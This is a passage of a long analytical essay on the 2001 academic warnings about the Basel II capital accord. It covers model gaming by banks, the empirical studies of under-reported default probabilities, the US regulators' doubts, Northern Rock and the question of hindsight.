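Suppose a bank's trading portfolio has a 99% one-day VaR of 10 and its returns follow a normal distribution. Each day the bank also sells an option for 1.2 that has a 0.8% chance of costing it 100. The option costs the bank money only in the worst market falls, when its other holdings lose more than 10. The bank gains an average of 0.4 a day from selling these options.

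| | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 10 | 8.8 |
| Capital under the 1996 rule | 95 | 83 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 11.5 | 90.3 |

VaR falls by the price of the option, 1.2, because the bank keeps that income on every day that affects the quantile. If the model leaves out the income, VaR stays at 10. VaR does not reflect the possible loss of 100 in either case, whereas expected shortfall rises almost eightfold. Counting VaR breaches does not reveal the added risk to the supervisor either, because the bank still has about 2.5 breaches a year, though two of them now cost an extra 100. A bank that wanted to hide the risk for longer would sell options that lose money much more rarely.

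The trick works best when the option adds to losses the bank is already making, which is also when it does the most harm. If the option instead lost 100 on days unrelated to the bank's other losses, VaR would rise from 10 to about 11.2.

In 1999, Dong-Hyun Ahn and colleagues worked out how a bank could best use options to lower its VaR. In 2000, Daníelsson gave a version in which the bank buys one option and sells another, with strike prices near its current VaR and the VaR it would like to report. The trade lowers reported risk but increases the worst losses and reduces expected profit. He admitted the example was stylised because it assumes the bank knows how likely its extreme losses are, but he thought a bank could easily design a strategy that did not need this knowledge.

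### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, one of the seven signatories, describes a more general version of the problem. In the 1970s Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy, where statistical relationships between money and the economy failed once officials tried to use them for control. Daníelsson states the law as "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." He added a corollary, "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose", and limited the corollary to regulatory purposes in the 2002 journal version.

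Daníelsson was concerned with endogenous risk, in which market participants' own trades move prices. But a model can also fail because the people who supply its inputs care about the result once it sets the bank's capital requirement. A loan officer who records doubts about a borrower's managers raises that requirement, and so has a reason to leave the doubts out.

"Breaks down" is too strong for bank lending. The internal models German banks used for regulation distinguished well between borrowers who would default and those who would not, but their estimated probabilities of default were too low.

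### When under-reporting pays

Jürg Blum, an economist at the Swiss National Bank, gave under-reporting a formal treatment. Blum (2007), in *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction*, first published his model as a working paper in January 2007, as Europe began to apply the new rules. A journal published it the following year. In simple form, a bank under-reports its risk when

S > q × F

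where S is the value of the capital it saves, q is the chance that the supervisor detects the false report, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a bank has lent 1 to each of 1,000 companies with a true PD of 0.5%, but reports it as 0.37%. On the November 2001 curve, its capital requirement falls from 59 to 52. If shareholders' money costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the lower requirement saves it 0.7 a year.

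The supervisor can compare the report with actual defaults. The reported PD implies 3.7 defaults a year, while the true one implies 5. Even an honest bank has bad years, so suppose the supervisor objects only if a bank with a true PD of 0.37% would have that many defaults or more in less than 5% of years. If defaults are independent, the threshold is eight. A bank with a true PD of 0.5% reaches it in only about 13% of years, so the penalty must be above 5, or more than seven times the yearly saving, to deter the bank. Several years of data would improve the odds of detection, but real defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank could blame the economy.

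A large fine does not solve the problem, because a bank can't lose more than it has. If hidden losses have left the bank with 3 of capital, a fine of 5 would ruin it, but its shareholders would lose only 3. Blum therefore proposed adding a leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that does not vary with risk. Shareholders with more of their own money in the bank gain less from taking risks with other people's money, and supervisors can impose a larger penalty if they find a false report. The Committee's later floors on modelled capital instead limit how much capital a bank can save by understating its risk.

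### One German company, two default probabilities

The most detailed evidence on credit risk comes from Germany. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the IRB approach, and these banks made about half of the loans. Like the study of German lending after Lehman's failure, theirs relied on the banks' staged move to the IRB approach, during which the banks reported PDs both for loans whose capital requirements depended on them and for loans whose requirements did not.

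The probability of default (PD) describes the borrower, not the loan, so two banks that lend to the same company should report roughly the same figure. The three economists compared the PDs reported for the same company in the same year and adjusted for differences between banks. The PDs were 22% to 29% lower when they affected a bank's capital requirement, which cut that requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

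Across all loans from 2008 to 2012, reported PDs averaged 1.8% for IRB loans and 2.6% for the others. Yet the IRB loans defaulted slightly more often and had a higher average interest rate, 8.8% against 7.9%. The higher rate suggests that the banks knew these borrowers were risky. The interest rates are less certain than the PDs because the economists had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only part of the sample.

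Behn and colleagues also calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for their IRB loans, an increase of 76%, if the formula had used actual default rates. This figure shows how far capital fell short of what the Committee had intended, but it is a poor measure of gaming because it includes honest errors, such as failing to foresee the recession of 2009. The comparison within companies isolates the effect of the capital rule much better, and that effect is smaller.

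The remaining gap is hard to explain as honest error. It persisted in every year of the sample, through a recession and a recovery. It was larger where under-reporting saved more capital, namely among safe borrowers, where the capital curve is steepest, and at banks with little capital to spare. Supervisors also approved the better-developed models first, which should have made the IRB estimates more accurate.

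But the results don't show that banks simply lowered figures they knew to be right. The PDs of existing loans did not change significantly when they moved to the IRB approach. The bias was worse in new loans. PDs underestimated actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before. Banks could produce this pattern by leaving out unfavourable impressions of new borrowers, or by lending to companies that looked better in the model than they were. Behn and colleagues said that their paper was not about "explicit manipulation" or "outright fraud". Of the four reasons, the paper gives stronger evidence that banks preferred favourable models and inputs than that they reported numbers they did not believe, though the interest rates suggest they did some of that too.

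### American loans and trading desks

American regulators collect banks' estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the probabilities of default (PDs) that 15 banks reported for the same loans between 2010 and 2013, using data on 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. For each loan, they measured how far a bank's PD was from the median of the reporting banks in the syndicate.

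Banks with less capital reported lower PDs. The difference in PD between poorly and well capitalized banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by a third.

A bank with little capital may be less cautious, and so sincerely see less risk. To test this, Plosser and Santos looked at how each bank's PDs changed as its own capital changed, which removes any lasting difference in attitude. The pattern remained, and it was stronger for companies without publicly traded shares, where a bank has more room for judgement. The PDs of weakly capitalised banks also explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans, as one would expect if the banks reported something other than their real opinion. A merely optimistic bank would have charged interest rates that matched its optimism. They kept their conclusion in the published version,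 *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018).

There are two reasons for caution. Some of the banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital, so they had less to gain from under-reporting. The American and German studies also disagree about where banks under-report most. The German economists expected and found the largest bias for safe borrowers, because a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected and found it for risky borrowers, because a bank must cut a high PD by more to save the same amount. Both predictions start from the same curve relating PD to capital, so each result is weaker confirmation than it would seem on its own. Both studies do find a link between low capital and low estimates.

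Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found a similar link in trading books in a 2017 paper. They counted the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded the VaR it had reported. A correct 99% VaR should produce fewer than one such day per quarter. When a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more of them in the next quarter. The effect was stronger when the financial system was under stress and at banks with large trading operations. Honest error could explain part of this, because a jump in volatility reduces banks' capital and also makes models that rely on older prices understate risk.

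### What happened to risk weights

Other economists have looked at the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets for whole banks. In a 2014 study of 115 banks in 21 rich countries, Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche found that this ratio fell once a supervisor had approved a bank's IRB models. It fell most at banks with little capital, in countries with weak legal support for supervision, and where the supervisor had many IRB banks to watch.

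Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models*, followed 52 listed European banks from 2007 to 2019. The average ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell from about 50% to 35%, which cut the basic 8% capital requirement from about €4.00 to €2.80 for every €100 of assets. In countries with lax regulation, the ratio fell noticeably as soon as banks adopted the IRB approach and then kept falling. In countries with strict supervision, it fell less at first, then stayed fairly stable or even rose.

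The ratios also became more alike, although the IRB approach was supposed to reveal differences between banks. Böhnke and colleagues took this as evidence that banks had found ways to lower their requirements without lowering their risk. The evidence is weaker than the comparisons of single borrowers, because a bank's ratio also falls when it buys safer assets. After the crisis many banks held more cash and government bonds, partly to meet new liquidity rules. But the shift to safer assets does not easily explain why strict supervision made such a difference.

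### The industry's reply

In 2013 the Basel Committee published two studies of why banks' risk weights differed. For the first, published in January, it gave banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. The capital their models required for the most diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. In the second, published in July, the Committee found that up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from real differences in the banks' assets. The rest could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark.

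Two industry bodies, the Institute of International Finance and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, used these results to defend the models. In their October letter to the Committee, IIF and ISDA (2013) argued that most of the variation reflected real differences between portfolios, and that much of the rest came from national supervisors' decisions and flexibility the Basel rules deliberately allowed. They cited the European Banking Authority, which had traced at least half of the variation in Europe to the structure of banks' balance sheets and their choice between the standardised and IRB approaches.

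They also said that banks had little room to manipulate their models. Supervisors imposed minimum values and checked the models, and banks often added a safety margin to their estimates. Under the "use test", a bank had to rely on the same models for its own decisions, such as setting interest rates, so a false probability of default (PD) would hurt its business.

This is a good reason not to treat every difference between banks as manipulation, but it does not explain the findings of the studies of single borrowers. Two banks' estimates for the same company should not differ because of the rest of their portfolios, and the German banks all worked under the same national rules. The use test should have kept reported PDs in line with interest rates. Yet German interest rates predicted defaults better than the reported PDs did, and in the United States the link between reported PDs and interest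 rates was weakest at the banks with the least capital.

Comparing banks also can't reveal a bias they share. If every bank reported PDs a quarter too low, their risk weights would look consistent. The convergence that Böhnke and colleagues found could therefore reassure a regulator who looked only at differences between banks.

The IIF and ISDA argued more convincingly against relying mainly on a leverage ratio, which they feared some regulators wanted. A leverage ratio requires the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, so it encourages banks to replace low-risk, low-return assets with riskier ones. A bank gains nothing under it by reporting a false PD, but can still adjust its positions to exploit the rule, as banks did under the 1988 accord. Blum avoided this problem by proposing the leverage ratio as an addition to the risk-based requirement, as the two associations also wanted.

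### Whether supervisors could catch it, and wanted to

The academics correctly predicted that supervisors would be short of staff, but they were wrong to expect the problem mainly in poorer countries. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters that all needed regular checks. The supervisor did not have enough people to examine all the models at once, so it generally took applications in the order they arrived.

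Punishment was also weak. Plosser and Santos noted that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly. If the supervisor's only response is to demand a better model, F in Blum's condition is close to zero, and a bank gains by under-reporting however good the supervisor is at detecting it. Plosser and Santos cited work by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, which implies that self-reporting needs an expected punishment larger than the loss from telling the truth.

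Some supervisors may also have had reasons not to look closely for gaming. Daníelsson and colleagues warned in 2001 that a regulator could use its discretion under Pillar 2 to give its own banks an advantage, and pointed out that Britain already enforced the old accord more flexibly than some other European countries. They wanted a mechanism to make countries apply Pillar 2 consistently. The gap that Böhnke and colleagues later found between strict and lax countries fits this warning, though it could also reflect differences in staff.

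Karen Petrou, who ran a consulting firm on financial regulation, thought the Committee had put its effort in the wrong place. In *Getting the Risk Right in Risk-Based Capital* (Petrou 2002), a speech at an American regulator's conference, she said that almost all the work on Basel II had gone into capital formulas and very little into supervision. She added that several American banks that met or exceeded their capital requirements had recently failed because of admitted supervisory mistakes and accounting errors.

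A supervisor can improve its chances of detecting gaming by collecting several banks' estimates for the same borrower, as American regulators began to do every quarter in 2009. Outside benchmarks seem to discourage under-reporting. In the German data, the bias was smaller for the few companies with an agency rating, against which a supervisor could check the bank's PD. But banks that know a supervisor will compare their estimates may report what they expect other banks to report, and Plosser and Santos warned that the comparison would then reveal less about the borrower.

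## What the Basel Committee did with the warnings, and how far the crisis bore them out

The Basel Committee published the final text of Basel II in June 2004, three years after the academics wrote to it. By then each of their warnings had one of four outcomes:

- unanswered, if the Committee kept the rule and gave no reason that dealt with the point;
- answered and rejected, if officials explained in public why the rule should stay;
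- partly met, if the Committee changed the rule in a way that reduced the problem but left much of it;
- met, if the Committee's change removed the problem.

A discounted warning is one that reaches a regulator in time to affect a decision, but that the regulator either leaves unanswered or answers and rejects. A regulator can have good reasons for doing so. The Committee moved several rules in the direction the academics wanted for reasons of its own, so such a change does not by itself show that a critic persuaded it.

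| Warning in 2001 | What the Committee had done by June 2004 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| VaR rules make banks sell together and deepen crashes | Kept VaR; officials replied in speeches that banks' models differ and that the requirements are only minimums | Answered and rejected |
| VaR ignores the size of extreme losses, and the usual models forecast badly | Kept the 1996 rule's 99% VaR, one-year data minimum and square-root rule | Unanswered |
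| Credit ratings are inconsistent, and nobody regulates the agencies | Kept ratings, let supervisors decide which agencies qualified, and declined to force ratings on small firms | Answered and rejected |
| Banks cannot model operational risk | Let banks use their own models, arguing that a charge would encourage better methods | Answered and rejected |
| Operational risk needs no capital | Kept the charge but cut its target from 20% to 12% of existing requirements | Partly met |
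| Capital requirements will amplify the business cycle | Flattened the curve for company loans and required stress tests | Partly met |
| Publishing more information can make a crisis worse | Shortened the list of items to publish, after respondents called it too far-reaching | Unanswered |
| Countries will apply Pillar 2 unevenly | Set up a group in which supervisors compare their practices | Partly met |
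| Supervisors, above all in poorer countries, will lack the staff to check models | Told countries outside its 13 members that they could adopt the rules later | Partly met |
| Banks will exploit the rules, for example with options that lose money beyond the VaR threshold | Made no change aimed at this | Unanswered |

The Committee met none of the ten warnings and discounted six, including the two that the academics had put first. Two of these classifications are debatable. Roger Ferguson and Andrew Crockett replied to the warning about forced selling in speeches, so it went unanswered if only the Committee's own documents count. The Committee rejected the academics' argument about capital for operational risk outright, but it did reduce the charge, because it had come to think that 20% was too high.

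Academics had said that models of operational risk could not work. In October 2002 the Basel Committee conceded that measures of this risk were "unlikely to attain the precision" of those for market and credit risk. It still wanted a capital charge, because it thought banks would otherwise put less effort into measuring the risk. It added that bankers who had seriously tried to build such models thought it possible. It also gave banks more freedom by dropping a planned minimum for the figures the models produced and keeping the detailed standards few, to encourage innovation.

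### The statement of 25 June 2001

Banks also had complaints when the consultation closed on 31 May 2001. GlobalCapital reported in *Not So Fast, Banks Tell Basel On Risk Capital Plan* that even the most sophisticated banks found the plan incomprehensible and too rushed, and that the American Bankers Association would miss the deadline. The Basel Committee posted the comments on its website over the following month. The LSE paper appeared in the last batch, at the end of June, along with 70 pages from Barclays, so its late posting does not show that the Committee treated the academics differently from banks.

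The Committee announced its first decisions on 25 June, 25 days after the deadline. According to its *Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), it had received more than 250 comments and would review them all thoroughly. But the main structure was already settled. The Committee remained "strongly committed" to the three pillars and to more risk-sensitive requirements, and cited the support it had received for both. The academics had little reason to object, since they had also praised more risk-sensitive ratios.

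The Committee also expected to lower the foundation IRB requirements for company and retail loans. It would cut the operational risk charge, and loans to small and medium-sized firms would probably need less capital than in the January draft. The statement did not mention the business cycle, forced selling, VaR or rating agencies, but it was a one-page press release that presented only highlights. Still, the first problem the Committee chose to fix was that its draft required too much capital.

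### Why the curve became flatter

The Committee had evidence for that view. In April 2001 it had asked banks to calculate how the January draft would change their capital requirements, and 138 banks from 25 countries took part. The Basel Committee's *Results of the Second Quantitative Impact Study* (2001) put the average increase in credit risk capital for large international banks at 6% under the standardised approach and 14% under the foundation IRB approach. The Committee had wanted the IRB approach to require slightly less capital than the standardised approach, so that banks had a reason to adopt it. Company loans caused most of the increase, and many banks blamed the steepness of the curve and the scaling factor of 1.56.

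On 5 November 2001, the Basel Committee proposed a lower and flatter curve for company loans. Its stated reasons were the wish to provide a modest incentive, feedback from the industry, and research by its own working groups. It did not mention the business cycle.

Later documents gave the same account for several months. In December, the Basel Committee's *Progress towards completion of the new Basel Capital Accord* (2001) named three issues for a final "quality assurance" review: the balance between risk sensitivity and clarity, the treatment of small firms, and the overall level of capital. The following May, the Committee told the G7 finance ministers in its *Report for the G7 Summit in Kananaskis* (2002) that it had lowered the IRB risk weights because the original ones were too high to encourage banks to use the approach. The report also mentioned, under Pillar 2, that stress tests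 could help banks prepare for bad economic conditions.

The Committee did not present the flatter curve as a way to limit swings over the cycle until the second half of 2002. The curve did limit them, but if that had been its main purpose, the Committee would probably have flattened the mortgage curve too, which it left as steep as before. The published record does not rule out that some members had the cycle in mind in 2001.

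The complaints of banks and small firms fared much better than the academics' warnings on the same four-way scale. The Committee met the complaint that the foundation IRB approach would cost large banks more than the simpler method. It also set out to meet the complaint that small firms would pay more for credit, and by July 2002 it had agreed that loans to them would need less capital than similar loans to large companies.

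### From 2002 to the final text

Even after the Committee had flattened the risk-weight curve and added stress tests, Daníelsson (2003) warned in March 2003 that Basel II might increase risk for individual banks and the whole system. Later changes did little to address this concern.

After November 2001, the Committee made almost no further progress in making its formula for company loans less cyclical. The final version looks less cyclical mainly because it leaves out expected losses, meaning the average loss a bank should anticipate each year. Banks were to cover these with provisions and, if those fell short, with capital. For the bank with 1,000 of loans in the earlier example, a rise in the average probability of default from 0.5% to 2% increases required capital from 56 to 92, or by 65%, compared with 75% under the November formula. With expected losses added back, the total rises from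 58 to 101, or by 74%.

The Committee did add a temporary safeguard. Under its October 2002 plan, the capital requirement of a bank using the advanced methods could not fall below 90% of the level under the 1988 accord in the first year, or 80% in the second. The Committee wanted time to correct the formulas if they turned out to be wrong. The final text kept similar temporary floors, but they could protect only against mistakes that showed up within a few years.

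### The American exception

US regulators were more suspicious of the models. Concerned about cost and complexity, they proposed applying Basel II to only 10 to 20 of the largest banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Basel Accords*. The most doubtful regulator was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures depositors and so bears part of the cost when a bank fails.

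The regulators then asked 26 institutions to calculate their capital under the text of June 2004. The preliminary capital figures were so low that on 29 April 2005 the Federal Reserve (2005) and the other agencies postponed their draft rule to study them. In the final results, published by the Federal Reserve (2006), minimum capital fell by 15.5% for the group as a whole and by more than 26% at half the institutions. *QIS 4 results are worrisome, say banking agencies* reported that one regulator told Congress the study showed "excessive reductions".

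The cuts were deepest for mortgages. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson (2008), in *The Sub-prime Crisis*, report that the risk weight for fully secured mortgages fell by 61.5% on average and by close to 90% at some institutions. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC from 2006, found it troubling that "a purely historical look at mortgage data might have justified such numbers". American house prices had risen for years and few borrowers had defaulted, so a model could produce a very low risk weight without any manipulation by the bank. The academics had made the same point about models that rely on data from calm periods.

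Investment Executive reported a revised timetable under which no American bank could start using Basel II before January 2008, with a transition of at least three years to follow. Minimum capital could not fall in 2008, and its fall was limited to 5% in 2009, 10% in 2010 and 15% in 2011. The regulators also kept the country's existing leverage ratio, which did not adjust for risk. Donald Powell, the FDIC's chairman in 2005, testified that no model could predict "the 100 year flood" for a bank's losses. He thought Basel II would make the leverage ratio more important than ever.

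Under the 1988 accord, for example, a $100 mortgage needed $4 of capital, and the average cut in the American impact study would have reduced that to about $1.54. But Herring (2007), a finance professor at the Wharton School, explained that an American bank needed top-quality capital worth at least 5% of its assets to be officially "well capitalised". That is $5 for the same mortgage, so a bank that held little besides mortgages could not have used most of the saving. The OCC (2006), the regulator of national banks, pointed out that the study's figures left out this limit.

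The FDIC's doubts resembled the academics' second argument, about statistical models of rare losses, but the two groups wanted different remedies. Daníelsson and colleagues had criticised the American practice of writing strict capital ratios into law and wanted supervisors to have discretion. The FDIC wanted a fixed ratio because it trusted neither the models nor supervisors' ability to correct them. Most of the world later accepted the FDIC's view, and Basel III includes a leverage ratio.

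American regulators had completed the Basel II rule for the largest banks by December 2007, when GAO's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007) reviewed it for Congress. In September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed, the simpler version for other banks was still a proposal, according to GAO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2008).

### Which rules governed which losses

Supporters of Basel II therefore had a straightforward defence, which Wood's *Basel II backlash* quoted in early 2008 from Klaas Knot, a Dutch supervisor who chaired the Basel Committee's group on risk management and modelling: "This crisis took place under the old Accord." Knot thought that Basel II would have made the crisis less severe, and his strongest example was the German bank Sachsen LB. It had promised to lend to separate legal entities that held mortgage securities, in case their other lenders withdrew. Basel II required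 capital against such promises from the start, but the 1988 rules required none until the money went out, so Sachsen LB promised far more than it could afford.

Knot's claim about the old accord is true of most of the early losses, but different parts of the banking system were under different rules. European banks could start using Basel II in January 2007 or wait until January 2008, when the most advanced methods became available.

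| Where the losses arose | Capital rule in force | Warnings that the losses can test |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities in banks' trading books, 2007 to 2008 | 1996 market-risk rule, mostly with banks' own VaR models | VaR |
| Promises to lend to separate entities, 2007 | 1988 accord | None |
| Mortgages and other loans at American banks, from 2007 | 1988 accord and a leverage ratio | None |
| The five largest American investment banks, 2007 to 2008 | A version of Basel II run by the Securities and Exchange Commission | VaR and reliance on banks' own models |
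| Company loans at large European banks, from 2008 | Basel II, often with the IRB approach | Procyclicality and model gaming |

The academics' complaints about VaR do not depend on when Basel II began, because banks had been using their own trading models since the late 1990s. Knot blamed the old accord for this too, since under it banks needed less capital for a risky loan once they had turned it into a traded security. Basel II was to close this gap with a new charge for defaults in the trading book, but the Committee had not yet agreed how the charge would work and did not plan to start it until 2010.

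The five investment banks fit Knot's argument less well. In 2004 their supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, adopted a rule that let their parent companies calculate capital by a method based on Basel II, and all five had joined by the end of 2005. Bear Stearns still reported a capital ratio above the expected 10% when it collapsed in March 2008. Its lenders had stopped renewing its short-term loans, a danger that no capital ratio measured. The rule was a national version of Basel II that relied on a small team of supervisors, so its failure counts only partly against the Committee's text.

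### Northern Rock

The British mortgage lender Northern Rock was one of the first banks allowed to use the IRB approach. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, gave its approval in June 2007. Three months later, depositors queued outside Northern Rock's branches in the first run on a British bank since 1866.

Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson, two OECD economists who worked on financial markets, set out the figures for June 2007. The ratios for the 1988 rules and the minimums in the last row follow from those figures.

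| | 1988 accord | Basel II |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | £113 billion | £113 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | £34 billion | £19 billion |
| Top-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| Top-quality capital as a share of total assets | 2% | 2% |
| Minimum total capital, at 8% | £2.7 billion | £1.5 billion |

Only the method of measuring Northern Rock's risk had changed. At the end of July, a month after its first profit warning, the bank increased its dividend. A member of Parliament later asked the chief executive, Adam Applegarth, why. He answered that the bank had just finished its two-and-a-half-year Basel II process, had consulted the FSA, and had "surplus capital" to return to its shareholders.

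Northern Rock's case strongly supports one of the academics' warnings, that the new requirements would let banks hold less capital at the top of a boom. The model cut the bank's minimum capital by more than two fifths just before the market turned. This happened under the FSA, a well-staffed regulator in a rich country, the kind the academics had thought might cope.

But Basel II did not cause the run. Northern Rock borrowed heavily from other financial firms, and when they stopped lending in August 2007 it could not replace the money. Neither the old accord nor the new one set a minimum for stable funding. The bank was also well above the 4% minimum for top-quality capital under the 1988 rules. European law let requirements fall by only 5% in 2007, so most of the surplus expected from Basel II was not yet available, and the bank cancelled the dividend in September before paying it. An American-style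 leverage ratio would have constrained the bank far more. At 5%, it would have needed about £5.7 billion of capital, but it had £2.2 billion of shareholders' equity.

### Did banks act before the rules began?

Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson think Basel II could have contributed to the crisis even before it took effect, because they believe banks began to rearrange their business as soon as they learned, in June 2004, that mortgages would soon need much less capital. An unnamed senior investment banker told them that his bank had been adopting "anticipatory strategies" for four or five years. American mortgage-backed securities issued without a government-sponsored guarantor grew from 7% of GDP in early 2004 to 18% in mid-2007. Applying the results of the American impact study to the whole banking system, the economists calculated that Basel II would have cut minimum capital by about $220 billion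 at the end of 2007.

Basel II would also have required capital against off-balance-sheet promises that the old rules exempted, which gave a bank preparing for it a reason to make fewer of them. The two economists argue that the capital saved on mortgages was large enough to outweigh this.

The timing fits their theory but also fits others. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson also blame low interest rates and a 2004 decision to make Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, hold 30% more than their minimum capital. That decision pushed business towards private issuers in the same years. American banks also knew from September 2005 that their capital requirements could not fall before 2009. Northern Rock is a better example, because its chief executive publicly linked the dividend to Basel II. But its assets had grown by more than a fifth a year on average since it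 became a bank in 1997, long before there was a Basel II text to anticipate.

Andrew Kuritzkes of the consulting firm Oliver Wyman suggested another way the rules could have done harm early. He told Wood that the enormous work of preparing for Basel II had drawn attention away from other dangers, such as a bank's dependence on short-term funding. This is plausible, but nobody can know what risk managers would have noticed with more time.

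### What later events confirmed, refuted and left untested

Later events fairly directly support about half of the academics' warnings, those about VaR and extreme losses, operational risk models, the business cycle, gaming and credit ratings. The match is inexact because the best evidence of gaming concerns under-reported probabilities of default, which the academics had not discussed, and the worst rating failures were in mortgage securities.

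Two more warnings, about uneven supervision and a shortage of supervisors, have weaker support. The gap between strict and lax countries could have other causes, and the clearest evidence of a staff shortage comes from Germany, but the academics had worried most about poorer countries.

The academics were wrong on other points. They claimed that operational risk needs no capital, which the misconduct fines after 2008 disproved, yet this was one of the few issues on which the Committee had moved towards their position. They also overstated how often VaR penalises diversification.

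The warning they put first, that VaR rules would cause crashes, remains untested, because banks that had lost their capital and funding in 2008 would have had to sell under almost any rule. The effect of Pillar 3 on a crisis is also unknown, because hardly any bank had begun to publish the required disclosures in 2007. Knot believed that these disclosures would have calmed investors that year by showing which entities owned bad mortgages. Avinash Persaud, who ran a liquidity advisory firm, argued that investors who know where the risks are concentrated will race one another to sell.

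The academics' broadest claim was that Basel II as a whole would make the financial system more prone to crises. The crisis of 2007 can neither confirm nor refute this, because Basel II had barely started. After 2009 the Committee changed the rules so much that the version the academics criticised never went through a full boom and downturn.

### The problem of hindsight

People remember the academic response because a crisis followed. The Committee received about 250 comments in 2001, many of them predicting some kind of harm, and it could not have known which ones would seem right in 2008. A fair assessment of the critics would also have to count the warnings that did not come true.

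The comments that regulators heeded are hard to assess. Small firms may have been right that the January draft would make their loans more expensive, but the Committee changed the draft, so their prediction was never tested. The same applies to the banks' complaint that the IRB approach would cost them too much. Events can publicly confirm a warning only if the regulator leaves at least part of the problem in place, so any list of vindicated critics will contain mostly people whom regulators ignored, even if regulators usually listen to the right ones.

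Other economists made predictions that remain unsettled for a similar reason. *The New Basel Capital Accord; The Devil is in the (Calibration) Details*, a formal analysis of the 2001 draft, listed five possible side effects:

- credit risk would gather in the institutions least able to measure it;
- banks using the foundation IRB approach would hold too many long-term loans of high quality with very little capital behind them;
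- the market for second-hand loans would become distorted;
- failing banks would be harder to deal with;
- banks would have reasons to misstate their provisions for losses.

The first two warnings concerned a draft formula that never came into force and did not cover the securities that caused the damage. They sound prophetic because banks held little capital against AAA-rated securities in the crisis, but a reader who knows the outcome can easily match a loosely worded warning to an event its writer did not have in mind.

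The academic response has this weakness too, because it predicted a system more prone to crisis without saying when or where the trouble would start. It did not mention mortgages, the sale of loans as securities, or banks' dependence on short-term borrowing, all central to the events of 2007. The Committee saw the danger of such loan sales more clearly than its critics did. In its October 2002 overview, it wrote that without strict rules for them the new accord would be "highly vulnerable to capital arbitrage".

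One of the warnings that most closely matched the crisis came from Michael Gordy of the Federal Reserve Board, who published the mathematics behind the IRB formula in 2003. The formula assumes a single worldwide economic factor and a well-diversified bank. If there were "pockets of risk", he wrote, it could require far too little capital from a regional or specialised lender. Northern Rock was such a lender, with three quarters of its assets in mortgage products. Gordy's warning was precise enough to check, and it concerned an assumption that the Committee had knowingly chosen so that the formula could treat each loan separately.

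Officials' forecasts were no more accurate than the critics' weaker ones. In the spring of 2007, the International Monetary Fund ranked credit risk lowest among the dangers to financial stability. It reported investment banks' stress tests in which most holders of securities backed by risky mortgages would lose nothing even after an unprecedented fall in American house prices.

The Committee's response to the warnings is better judged by what it could have checked before June 2004 than by the crisis. On the warning about forced selling, it had theoretical models and two historical episodes that bank rules had not caused, but no measurement of how many banks would reach their limits. A cautious regulator could reasonably have asked for more evidence, though it could also have tried to collect some. On the warning about the business cycle, simulations with real loan data were available by early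 2004, and the Committee expected capital ratios to fluctuate more. It also knew the weaknesses of VaR, because it had published a list of them in 1996.

The case against the Committee is strongest for operational risk, because a few years of records could not support an estimate of a one-in-1,000-year loss. In 2001 the academics had objected to the lack of data, and the Committee could have checked their objection with simple arithmetic.

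## Why the warnings had so little effect

Of the ten warnings in the academic response, the Committee discounted six and fully addressed none. Political scientists have written a good deal about the Basel II negotiations, mostly to explain why large banks benefited so much from the rules. Their work and the official record suggest seven explanations for why the warnings had so little effect, and each implies a pattern that readers can check.

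| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Industry influence | Warnings that suited large banks changed the rules more than warnings that did not |
| Mandate | Warnings about single banks did better than warnings about the whole system |
| Shared belief in measuring risk | Officials answered evidence of bad models by asking for better models |
| Form of the criticism | Critics who supplied tested numbers did better than critics who supplied concepts |
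| Sunk cost and timetable | Early objections did better than late ones |
| Good times | Warnings did better after heavy losses |
| Disagreement among experts | Warnings that experts agreed on did better than contested ones |

Ten warnings are too few for statistical analysis, and sorting them takes judgement. But there is still reason to doubt an explanation that fits the ten outcomes badly.

### Industry influence

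Ranjit Lall, a political scientist and former Bank of England economist, argues in *From failure to failure* (2012) that large banks captured the process because they were involved first. He reasons that early decisions are hard to reverse once regulators and firms have put money and effort into them, so groups that join later can change only details. The first to join were the members of the Institute of International Finance (IIF), the large banks' lobby in Washington, whose leaders knew Committee members personally and heard early what they were planning.

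The IIF asked for recognition of banks' own credit risk models in November 1997, ten months before the Committee announced that it would review the 1988 accord. Officials were doubtful at first. In September 1998, Bank of England economists presented a study that found "significant hurdles" to using banks' internal ratings, because the ratings were not transparent. Two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were much less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's outline of June 1999 gave the idea only a few paragraphs.

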